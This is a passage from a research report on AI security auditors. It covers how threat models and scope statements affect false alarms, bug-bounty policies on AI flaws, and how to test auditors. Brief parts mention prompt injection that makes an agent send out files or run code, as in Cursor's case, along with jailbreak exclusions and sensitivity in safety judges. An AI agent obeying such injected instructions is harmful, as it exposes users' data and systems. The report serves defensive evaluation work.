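The filtering saved maintainers a lot of work, whatever the reasons for removal. An ImageMagick maintainer told the pilot's organisers that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 2,000 findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and 99 would take about 50 to 100.

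By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported problems and released 14 of the fixes. Some of the other 44 may have been valid reports still waiting for attention, so the 56% fix rate doesn't measure precision. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Microsoft investigation with MDASH that led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that gave a local user full control of the machine. These eight are the most informative about scope because each shows an attacker crossing a boundary that the kernel is supposed to enforce. The other reports may be just as valid, but the number of fixes doesn't establish that.

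### What SastAI learned from old verdicts

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, developed SastAI to judge warnings from conventional analysers. More than 80% of these warnings can be false. Its developers used about 8,000 warnings, each with a human verdict, from over 200 software packages. A large model turned the verdicts and the analysts' reasons into general patterns, which the system gives to a smaller model that judges new warnings. Red Hat reports that the patterns improved common measures of performance by about 10% on average.

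This test compares results with and without written knowledge, but the knowledge isn't specific to a project. The developers kept each package's warnings together so that the patterns would be tested on packages they hadn't come from. A pattern that worked only for the image converter would have been useless in that test. Some of the analysts' reasons may have concerned trust, for example that only an administrator can edit a certain kind of file, but Red Hat doesn't report separate results for such patterns.

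The average also doesn't show whether the tool dismisses more real vulnerabilities, which is the main risk. Red Hat's developers rightly tried to remove as many false alarms as possible without doing so. An average gain of ten points could combine a 25-point rise in the share of false alarms removed with a five-point drop in the share of real vulnerabilities kept.

More capable models gained less from the patterns because they could reason through the code by themselves. They still need threat models, though, because better reasoning can't supply facts that the code doesn't contain.

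SastAI also gives the model only the patterns that match the current warning, because smaller models can make errors or miss parts of the text when given too much of it. The same approach could work for a long threat model if the system retrieves each rule together with its exceptions. Otherwise the auditor might receive the rule that settings files are trusted without the exception for settings inside pictures.

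### What outsiders can check

Company figures are most convincing when outsiders can check what was counted. Codex Security's findings had led to 14 CVEs by March 2026, and anyone can look up the Linux fixes that resulted from MDASH's reports. These are good evidence that the tools find real vulnerabilities. A false-alarm rate is harder to check because it depends on findings that the company discarded or kept private, and on how it counted the rest.

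Anthropic publishes more about its scanning programme than most companies do, but outsiders still question its results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 findings, or about 8%, and that 13 of 27 severity ratings were too high. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, notes that Anthropic's true-positive rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% and asks how the company counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Duplicate reports can waste maintainers' time even when the flaw is real.

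The makers could measure what their threat models contribute. Codex Security keeps its threat model as text that users can edit, so OpenAI could rescan the same commits with that text left blank. Microsoft says comparing a new AI model with MDASH's current ones takes a single configuration change, and switching off the threat models might not be much harder. The companies may have run such comparisons privately. Until one of them publishes the results, including any real vulnerabilities missed because of the threat models, their figures can't show whether threat models prevent many false alarms or hardly any.

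## Surveys of written security policies

A scope statement can reduce false alarms only if a project has written one, the auditor can find it, and it is clear enough to determine whether the issue in question is in scope. Surveys of security policies suggest that many projects fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Where projects keep their threat models

Nesbitt, who ran the AI auditors on curl, also collected about 500 open-source repositories that contain a threat-model file. The file names vary (e.g. `THREAT-MODEL.md`, `threat_model.md` and `ThreatModel.md`), and some files are three folders deep, so an auditor has to search for them.

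Far fewer than 500 projects may have a usable threat model. Nesbitt's figure seems to come from a list posted in July 2025 under the username andrew, *threat model files and documentation found in public github repos*. The list includes the threat models of well-known projects such as Jaeger and Backstage, but also homework, blog posts, prompts asking an AI to write a threat model, and one glossary entry in five languages. At least 11 entries come from a single repository about hacking, including pages on worms and rootkits. At least seven others appear to be copies of one document from Chromium, the project behind Chrome.

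The list also leaves out some good policies, because it seems to come from a search for filenames. Curl's exclusions are in `VULN-DISCLOSURE-POLICY.md`, and Node.js's threat model is in `SECURITY.md`. The list doesn't include the number of repositories Nesbitt searched, so it can't be used to estimate what share of projects have a threat model. It predates the threat models that Apache's projects prepared for their 2026 scan.

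Some of those projects now tell auditors where to find the threat model. A change to Apache JMeter's docs added a threat model and a one-line `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents look for when they open a project. The line points to `SECURITY.md`. Potiuk, of Apache's security team, proposed the same two files for APISIX, which manages traffic between programs, so that scanners could find a threat model three folders down. Adding these files takes almost no work and removes one reason for an auditor to miss the threat model.

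### A standard format that auditors don't seem to use

A standard file could solve the same problem for every project. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a machine-readable one called Security Insights, in which a project describes its security practices. Maintainers could already use version 1.0 to state which areas were in and out of scope (OpenSSF, 2023). As of May 2026, Nesbitt had not seen a scanner that used this information.

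That doesn't seem to have changed. OpenSSF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* names four tools that support the format. They read and check the files or assess a project's general security practices, and OpenSSF doesn't describe any of them as filtering findings by scope. Other tools may do so, and an AI auditor could open the file on its own while exploring a project.

The file might not help much even then. Under OpenSSF's *Security Insights (v2.2.0)*, both scope lists are optional, and each entry is free text with no separate field for a reason. The image converter's developers could validly write either "settings-file crashes" or a full sentence explaining who writes the settings file. The file can also link to a longer policy, which is probably more useful to an auditor.

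OpenSSF warns that each file contains a project's own claims, which may be outdated or wrong. It also says that each file describes the version of the software it comes with. An auditor should therefore read the copy in the version it is examining, although that doesn't help if nobody has updated the file.

### Four ways to say what doesn't count

Well-known projects write their exclusions quite differently. Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser, Django is a toolkit for building websites in Python, and Homebrew installs software, mainly on Macs. The last column shows how the converter's developers might use each form:

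| Project | Form | Example | For the image converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js | Lists of what it trusts and doesn't | It trusts the operating system and the developer's own code, but not data arriving over the network | "We trust the settings file. We don't trust pictures." |
| Django | Code samples of invalid reports | The reporter passes unchecked input to an internal function and blames the function | A sample that calls the tile-size routine directly with a negative number |
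| Chrome | An attacker it can't defend against | Someone at the machine who can already run code as the user | "An attacker who can already run programs as the operator is out of scope." |
| Homebrew | Named exclusions, each with a paragraph of reasons | A mismatch between the documentation and the program's behaviour | "Crashes from the settings file don't count, because the operator writes it." |

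The Node.js form applies to the most cases, but the auditor has to work out which inputs a finding depends on. Django's samples are easier to match and would cover the proof of concept mentioned earlier, which bypassed the usual checks by calling an internal function. However, an auditor could apply a sample too broadly and dismiss a flaw that is also reachable through a public page. Homebrew combines its exclusions with a short threat model based on a single-user computer, so the auditor can check one against the other.

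Security policies also vary widely in length. According to the Apache Software Foundation's guidance to projects, the security model for Apache Commons, a collection of Java libraries, is only that possibly malicious input isn't safe unless the documentation says otherwise. Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs, has a long document on what each kind of user can do and what administrators are responsible for. The Commons rule settles many reports, but an auditor still has to check each function's documentation for exceptions.

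The foundation also recommends that people who deploy software write a threat model for their whole system, using the threat models of its parts. A website that lets customers upload settings to the converter would need one, because the converter's own threat model assumes that the operator writes those settings.

In their guide for maintainers, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson advise projects to list the configurations they forbid or don't worry about, since tools often report exploits that need full administrator access or a bizarre setup. They say such a list doesn't guarantee better reports, but maintainers can point to it when they decline one.

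### Whether reasons help with new cases

Chrome's rule that attackers at the machine are out of scope could be used to test Nesbitt's claim that reasons help readers apply a rule to new cases. A project could copy the rule without Chrome's reason for it, which is that a browser can't defend against the operating system.

An auditor then reports that malware from an email attachment, running as the user, can read the browser's saved data. The rule alone doesn't exclude this report, because the attacker is on another continent. If the rule included its reason, the auditor could tell that the browser can't defend against this attack either and that the finding is out of scope.

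Suppose a library has a public terminal that lets visitors use only the browser, and a flaw in the browser lets a visitor start other programs. The rule alone excludes this finding because the visitor is at the machine. But the reason for the rule doesn't support excluding it, because the browser's failure gave the visitor access they didn't have before. The project should get to decide whether it ever promised to contain such visitors.

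So a reason can extend an exclusion in one case and limit it in another, while a list of bare rules would need to cover both cases in advance. AI auditors may not use reasons this well. Nesbitt's argument is based on experience, mainly one set of scans of curl, rather than an experiment comparing the same exclusions with and without reasons. In the RuleWeaver tests, models correctly applied only about a third of the exceptions written out for them, and working out an unwritten exception from a reason is probably harder.

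A vague reason, such as "Applications should cope with crashes", could also lead an auditor to dismiss nearly any crash, including one that an attacker can trigger at will.

### Routing a finding through a threat model

A more formal approach is to specify exactly how the reader should reach a verdict. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, publishes a rubric for threat models, and Apache Magpie (2026) follows it. Magpie is a set of instructions and tools that lets AI agents help maintainers with security reports, code reviews and releases. Its threat model lists 36 promises and 17 things that Magpie doesn't provide. Like SPECA's list of actors, it also specifies which people and inputs to trust.

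Each statement has a label that shows whether it came from the project's documentation, a maintainer who confirmed it on the record, a cautious assumption, or somebody's reading of the code. Only documented or confirmed statements can justify closing a report. This rule is a sensible safeguard against wrong guesses when an AI drafts the threat model.

To judge a report, the reader identifies the component, the inputs the attacker controls and the kind of attacker, and then asks these questions in order, stopping at the first "yes":

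| Step | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it exactly match a known non-issue? | Close |
| 2 | Is the component unsupported? | Close |
| 3 | Does it need an unsupported configuration? | Close |
| 4 | Is the fault in other software that Magpie uses as documented? | Close |
| 5 | Must the attacker control a trusted input? | Close |
| 6 | Must the attacker have a power that the model rules out? | Close |
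| 7 | Does it concern something Magpie says it doesn't provide? | Close |
| 8 | Does it break one of Magpie's promises? | Valid |
| 9 | None of the above | Escalate as a gap in the model |

In the document's worked example, the reported problem is that Magpie's tool for GitLab, a code-hosting service, follows a redirect to another site and sends the user's access token there. Steps 1 to 7 don't close the report, because the tool is supported, the threat model includes attackers on the network, and no disclaimer covers the problem. The report is valid at step 8, with critical severity, because Magpie promises that this tool won't forward credentials to another site.

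The same procedure would close the report of the converter's ordinary settings crash at step 5. If the settings were inside a stranger's picture, the attacker would control only an untrusted input, so the report would reach step 8. The report would be valid if the converter's developers had promised to handle malicious pictures safely. If they had made no promise either way, it would go to a person at step 9.

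All the reasons for closing a report come before the question about broken promises, so an overly broad exclusion overrides a promise. Magpie's developers found this problem when they tested the draft on about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner warnings. Three statements would have closed reports of problems that the project had fixed. One listed Magpie's development tools as unsupported, although the project had fixed a flaw that let one of those tools follow links out of its sandbox. The developers narrowed the three statements, and a review led them to narrow two more. They also added five promises to cover gaps that the test had exposed.

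After these changes, none of the fixed problems would have been closed. The developers had adjusted the model using the same cases, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. The draft's three failures are more informative, because people who knew the project well had written it carefully. A team that writes an exclusion list could run the same check on its own past vulnerabilities in an afternoon or so.

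The test can't show how many false alarms the model would remove, because nearly all the cases were real problems. The section for known non-issues is also still empty, so step 1 doesn't yet close anything.

### What AI companies' policies cover

Reading many policies side by side shows how often they disagree. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies with AI products handle vulnerability reports from outsiders. Many of these companies run *bug bounties*, which pay for valid reports. The researchers counted how often the policies placed particular AI problems in or out of scope:

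| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |
| *All 18 kinds* | *94* | *46* |

The policies agree most when they describe the harm, such as reading another customer's data, and less when they name a technique or an unwanted kind of output. This makes sense because one technique can have very different effects. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaking partly because it affects only the user's own session. This reasoning resembles the argument that the converter's operator gains nothing by crashing the program. But if a stranger's web page made the model send out a user's files, the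 attack would cross a trust boundary, and an exclusion that names a technique could hide it.

Some companies give reasons for their exclusions. Eight say the excluded problem has no demonstrable security impact, seven say the model is behaving as expected, and five say nobody can reproduce the problem reliably. Many others list exclusions without giving reasons.

Companies leave AI vulnerabilities unaddressed far more often than they disagree about them. Of the 264 companies, 96 had no reporting channel that Piao and colleagues could find, and 115 accepted reports but had not updated their policies to address AI vulnerabilities. Even prompt injection, one of the best-known attacks on AI products, appears only 14 times in the table. An auditor that relied on these policies would usually have to guess how a company treats AI vulnerabilities.

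These figures don't apply directly to an auditor that reads ordinary code, because they concern problems specific to AI and the policies mostly tell outsiders what they may report or be paid for. A company may refuse to pay for a problem and still want to know about it. Eight of the companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI problems to a separate channel. If a company's own team used the bounty policy as an auditor's scope statement, the auditor could drop findings the team would want to fix.

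The researchers also found 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 companies between 2018 and 2025, more than half of which concerned scope or which vulnerabilities were eligible. The bank Nubank described its exclusion of applications built on language models as temporary. An auditor using last year's copy of such a policy could easily apply a rule that is no longer in force.

Treating a policy's silence about a type of vulnerability as an exclusion would be a mistake. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it still fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent. An auditor that reported only what the policy listed would have left out this flaw, while one following Magpie's rule for gaps would have sent it to a person.

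## How to test whether an AI auditor respects declared boundaries

A team can test its auditor by giving it the same code and findings several times and changing only the scope or threat-model statement. The team needs findings whose status it already knows, including valid findings, scope errors and code errors. The auditor judges each finding, explains its verdict and rates the severity. Any difference in the verdicts beyond ordinary variation between runs must come from the change in the statement.

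This tests triage; to test how a statement affects discovery, the team would have to run a complete audit with each version. Those audits are harder to compare because the findings change from run to run. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) scanned the same production code twice with each model. Only 35% to 83% of the vulnerabilities a model found in either run turned up in both, depending on the model. A fixed list of findings avoids this problem, so it is a sensible place to start.

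### Five versions of the instructions

For the image converter, the five versions might be:

| Version | Text added to the auditor's instructions |
|---|---|
| No statement | Nothing |
| Strict instruction | "Report only problems that you are confident are real and serious. Leave out anything doubtful." |
| True statement | "Pictures may come from anyone. The person running the converter writes the settings file." |
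| Another project's statement | "Chat messages may come from anyone. The person running the server installs the plug-ins." |
| Reversed statement | "Pictures may come from anyone. Settings files may come from anyone too." |

A real threat model is much longer, and the team should lengthen the strict instruction to match it.

Comparing the true statement with no statement measures the total effect the team would notice in practice. Part of that effect could come from the auditor being more cautious in general. The strict instruction shows how much the team could gain just by asking for fewer reports. It would probably remove the least convincing findings, including some code errors, so the team should count scope errors and code errors separately.

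As a control, a tester can give the auditor another project's statement, which looks like a threat model but contains nothing about the converter. If it removes as many scope errors as the true statement, the auditor is reacting to the presence of a policy and not to its content. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports a related effect in models that judged whether AI agents had behaved safely under a written policy. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and committee notes to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of the verdicts.

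The reversed statement changes only one assumption in the true one. The settings-file findings should change from out of scope to valid, and the verdicts on all other findings should stay the same. The team has to relabel the affected findings before scoring this version. *SingGuard* (2026) did the same with training data for a content filter, working out each correct label again whenever the rules changed.

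The copy of the code must not contain the project's real policy, because the auditor may read it even in the version with no statement. The auditors in *not a security issue* found curl's policy on their own. A model may also remember a famous project's policy from its training. The threat model Tarreau proposed for the Linux kernel would make a realistic true statement, but an auditor given a reversed version might recognise the change. A private or little-known project is safer for comparing true and reversed statements.

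### What to measure

Suppose the list has the familiar 20 valid findings and 80 false alarms, half of them scope errors. With the true statement, the auditor removes 32 scope errors and one valid finding. The table compares this with removing 33 findings at random:

| | Valid findings left | Scope errors left | Code errors left | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 20% |
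| True statement | 19 | 8 | 40 | 67 | 28% |
| Random removal (average) | 13 | 27 | 27 | 67 | 20% |

Random removal shortens the list just as much, but it doesn't improve precision and loses about seven valid findings. It would lose at most one only about once in 600 tries, so the auditor in the example is clearly choosing what to remove. The strict instruction is a harder comparison because even an auditor that has no information about trust can choose better than chance.

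The team should report the share of scope errors removed (32 of 40, or 80%) separately from the share of valid findings kept (19 of 20, or 95%). It is also useful to count the code errors removed, because a large number probably means the auditor has become stricter in general.

A third measure is the share of affected findings that the auditor judges correctly under both the true and the reversed statement. Suppose 30 of the 40 scope errors depend on who writes the settings file. The auditor rejects 24 of them with the true statement, accepts 27 with the reversed one, and gets both verdicts right for 22, so it scores 73%. An auditor that tossed a coin for each verdict would score 25% on average, and one that accepted all 30 both times would score zero, even though half of its verdicts would be right.

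Precision is unsuitable for this comparison because it can rise even if the auditor ignores the statement. Under the reversed statement, 50 of the 100 findings are valid, so the precision of an auditor that reported everything both times would rise from 20% to 50%.

The last measure is severity error, the number of levels the auditor's rating is above or below the correct one. The team should count overrated and underrated findings separately, as Al Haddad and colleagues did, because the two can cancel out in an average. It should also compare ratings only for valid findings that the auditor kept in both versions. Otherwise the average could change just because the auditor dropped a few minor findings.

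Always answering "medium" is a good baseline for severity. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes a test on bug bounty reports in which the best prompt gave the correct level for just under 50% of reports, ten percentage points better than that baseline. Every prompt led to overrating at least 45% of the reports. Because errors are this common, the team should look for the specific changes a statement ought to cause. For example, a statement that each conversion runs in a throwaway process should lower the ratings of bugs that only cause a crash.

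### How many findings the test needs

Each version covers the same findings, so the team can compare the verdicts one finding at a time. McNemar's test uses only the findings on which two versions' verdicts differ. If neither version were better, these differences should favor each about equally often.

Suppose the true statement removes 32 of the 40 scope errors and the strict instruction removes 12, with ten removed by both. Then 22 errors disappear only with the true statement and two only with the strict instruction. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about four times in 100,000. *Trusting the Tool* provides a real example with 83 vulnerable functions. The model judged ten correctly only with true notes and one only with false notes, which would happen by chance about once in 85 tries.

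The test is much worse at detecting lost vulnerabilities, because there are fewer of them. If a statement made the auditor lose five of the 20 valid findings and recover none, the result would still just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Losing one of 20, as in the example, is compatible with a true loss rate of about 1% to 24%. The team should therefore decide how large a loss it could accept and include enough vulnerabilities in the test to rule out a larger one.

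A rough formula gives the number of scope errors needed to compare the true statement with the strict instruction:

n ≈ 8(p + q) / (p − q)²

Here p is the share of scope errors that only the true statement removes, and q is the share that only the strict instruction removes. The 8 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the team needs about 44 scope errors.

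If the auditor loses none of n valid findings, the team can be 95% confident that the true loss rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a loss rate above 5%, the team needs 60 valid findings if the auditor loses none, or about 93 if it loses one.

These numbers assume that the findings are independent, which is rarely true. Ten findings in one project may depend on the same sentence, and an auditor that misreads it will get all ten wrong. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of findings per project and ρ measures how alike the results within a project are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose ρ is 0.2, which is a guess that a small pilot could improve, and each project supplies ten scope errors and five valid findings:

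| | If independent | Correction | Corrected | Projects needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope errors | 44 | × 2.8 | 123 | 13 |
| Valid findings | 60 | × 1.8 | 108 | 22 |

The number of valid findings determines the size of the test. If each project also has ten code errors, 22 projects would give 550 findings, and judging each finding three times under each of five versions would take 8,250 verdicts. Most of the work would be establishing the correct answers. A team that cares only about its own project can use a smaller set, but the result will apply only to that project and its statement.

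The team can estimate the uncertainty in the final figures by redrawing whole projects at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the results each time. Tal and colleagues did this 4,000 times with their 20 applications. Redrawing individual findings instead would make the results look more certain than they are.

Repeated runs show how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. When Weng and colleagues sent the same request three times, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts disagreed in 0.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 mini's in 6.8%. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning altered 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts, so most of that apparent sensitivity to wording was ordinary variation between runs. Three runs on 40 findings still give a sample of only 40, so the simplest approach is to take the majority verdict for each finding before applying McNemar's test.

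Five versions allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them may well show a striking difference by chance, so the team should choose its main comparisons before seeing any results. Three would be enough. The team could compare scope errors under the true statement and the strict instruction, compare valid findings with the true statement and with no statement, and count the verdicts that change when the true statement is reversed.

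The team should also record exactly which model it used. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that more than a fifth left the exact model version unclear. Results can differ a lot between models. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that a more detailed prompt and a map of the code raised a severity-weighted count of findings by 86% for a small model but by only 2% for GPT-5.5. A team that changes its model should therefore repeat at least part of the test.

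### Hard cases

Almost any auditor would do well on a test made up only of obvious cases. The team should include pairs of findings that fall on opposite sides of the boundary, such as a crash caused by an ordinary settings file and the same crash caused by settings embedded in an image from a stranger. The team should score these pairs separately, because a large number of easy cases could hide failures on them.

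The layout of the statement may matter. When Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions from beside the rules they modified to a separate section at the front, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed beyond ordinary variation in three of the four small models they tested. A team could run the true statement in both layouts, choose the one that works better, and check that choice on findings it hasn't used before.

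If a finding involves an input that the statement doesn't cover, such as the converter's colour profiles, the auditor should ask who supplies it. One answer might settle a dozen findings, so the auditor should group them under a single question.

Other statements are out of date or wrong. If the code now contains a page where customers can upload a settings file, the auditor should report the crash and point out that the code contradicts the statement. It should do the same if the statement promises a check for negative sizes that the code lacks. An auditor that quietly follows either statement fails the test, even though it did as it was told.

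Chains of flaws are probably the hardest cases. Suppose a stranger can supply a picture that sets the name of the converted file, and the converter will overwrite an existing file of that name. This flaw is more serious than it might seem, because the stranger could use it to replace the settings file and then trigger the memory corruption that the threat model excludes. The auditor should report the two flaws as one attack and rate the severity of the whole.

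An auditor that has already discarded the settings crash may never notice that it forms a chain with another flaw. The auditor should therefore still have access to the list of excluded findings while it examines the rest. The test must also present both flaws together in these cases, because an auditor that sees one finding at a time can't connect them.

The appropriate responses are:

| Situation | What the auditor should do |
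|---|---|
| The statement excludes the finding, and the auditor sees no other way for an attacker to reach it | Label it out of scope, cite the sentence, and list it as an ordinary bug |
| The statement doesn't cover the input | Ask the question that would settle it |
| The code conflicts with the statement | Report the finding and the conflict |
| An excluded bug completes an attack that is in scope | Report the whole chain |

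None of these responses deletes the finding. Kamba and colleagues' filter also kept the findings it disputed, which let the researchers discover later that some were valid.

The results should record the auditor's questions separately. An auditor that asked about every finding would never dismiss a real vulnerability, but it would not save anyone any work. Galea Curmi and Wilde count unresolved findings as false reports, which discourages a model from hedging. That would be unfair where asking is the correct response, so this test should count necessary questions as successes and unnecessary ones against the auditor.

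### Where the correct answers come from

Maintainers are the obvious choice to define what their project promises. Their past decisions are less reliable as an answer key, because similar reports can get different verdicts. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, studied 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for vulnerability reports. They found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the reporter with the lower reputation got it in 25%.

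Some of those differences may be justified. In one example, Palo Alto Software fixed a problem that let another site display its page inside a hidden frame and trick visitors into clicking on it. Kubernetes classed a nearly identical report as merely informative because nothing sensitive could be changed that way.

Maintainers may also apply rules that they haven't written down, so the team should record both what the statement implies and what the maintainers decided for each finding. If an auditor follows the statement and the maintainers disagree with the result, the statement needs correcting, and the auditor shouldn't lose marks.

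Independent raters can determine the correct verdict on each finding under the statement. They are essential for the reversed statement, because no maintainer has ruled on findings under an invented threat model. Two people should judge each finding separately, without seeing the auditor's verdict, and record how often they agree before discussing their differences. Evertz and colleagues used this procedure for their 72 papers. If two careful people can't agree on what a sentence excludes, the team should probably rewrite it before blaming the auditor.

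A working exploit gives stronger evidence if the team replays it with only the access the statement allows. As the replayed Linux exploits showed, an attack that works with full privileges may fail with ordinary ones. For the converter, the attacker's account could submit a picture but not access the settings file. The team can then repeat the exploit with control of the settings file to check the labels for the reversed statement. A failed replay doesn't prove the finding is invalid, because someone else might write a better exploit.

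The test must also check that the exploit triggers the right flaw. A common rule is that the exploit must crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Lee and colleagues point out that this rule can reject a valid exploit that reaches the same flaw by a route the repair missed. They ran each exploit on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions and had a model interpret the results. In their checks, 99.1% of the exploits the model accepted were valid, and it accepted 97.2% of the valid ones.

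Kamba and colleagues rank evidence from strongest to weakest as a developer's fix, a maintainer's acknowledgement, an independent reproduction, and the researchers' own analysis. That order makes sense for showing that a bug exists, but it works less well for scope because developers also fix ordinary bugs. An exploit that crosses a declared boundary is better evidence about scope than a fix is.

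Finally, the answers must not be in the model's training data. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of a test set to a model's training data, the model's F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Liu and Böhme used only vulnerabilities that became public after their model's training cutoff. Galea Curmi and Wilde used flaws that nobody had yet published, although the source code may have been in the model's training data. The Ethereum contest reports in *SPECA* would be convenient for a pilot, but newer models may have been trained on text about the contest.

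### The closest published tests

No published experiment on AI auditors appears to include all five versions. Benchmarks of false alarms mostly test whether a model understands the code. For example, AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduced Deception Benchmark, which uses 14,822 samples to test whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from code that looks risky but is safe.

The closest test seems to be another part of the HackerOne study. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge reports about leaked information, with and without the company's list of what was in scope. They also tried giving it similar past reports, with reasons for any rejections:

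| Information given to GPT-5 | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The report only | 87% | 29% |
| The report and scope list | 77% | 33% |
| The report and similar past reports | 89% | 86% |
| All three | 79% | 86% |

Adding the scope list made GPT-5 reject about ten percentage points more of the valid reports both times, but few or no additional invalid ones. GPT-5 became stricter and worse at telling valid reports from invalid ones, with d′ falling from 0.59 to 0.30 when it had no past reports to consult. This is the most direct evidence so far that a scope statement can do harm.

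The experiment by Zheng and colleagues provides little evidence about threat models, because its scope lists marked web addresses and other assets as in or out of scope but didn't state whom the company trusted. The researchers think the lists were too general to help. Some lists may also have differed from the scope that applied when the reports were filed, because the researchers looked up each company's scope page during the experiment and some reports were years old. The past reports helped a great deal, and they explained why reviewers had rejected similar claims. That fits the idea that reasons are more useful than lists, but the past reports also gave GPT-5 the outcomes of very similar cases, which may account for some of the improvement.

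Tests in other fields come closer to the reversed statement. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, showed models the same image under different moderation policies. A policy for medical education might allow a picture that a policy for families would block. Their paired score gives credit only when a model handles the change correctly:

| Model | Verdicts correct | Paired score (out of 100) |
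|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 19 |

These models are no longer the best available, and judging images is a different task from security auditing. But the gap between the columns shows that the test needs a paired measure, because a model can get more than half of its verdicts right and still seldom change a verdict when the policy changes.

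Weng and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had models judge written records of agents' behaviour. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Rewording a policy without altering its meaning caused no extra changes in the verdicts of the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. However, their lenient policy raised the threshold for calling something a violation, while reversing a trust assumption changes who the attacker can be. A model could pass their test by becoming more lenient about everything, but that would not be enough to tell a stranger's settings file from the operator's.
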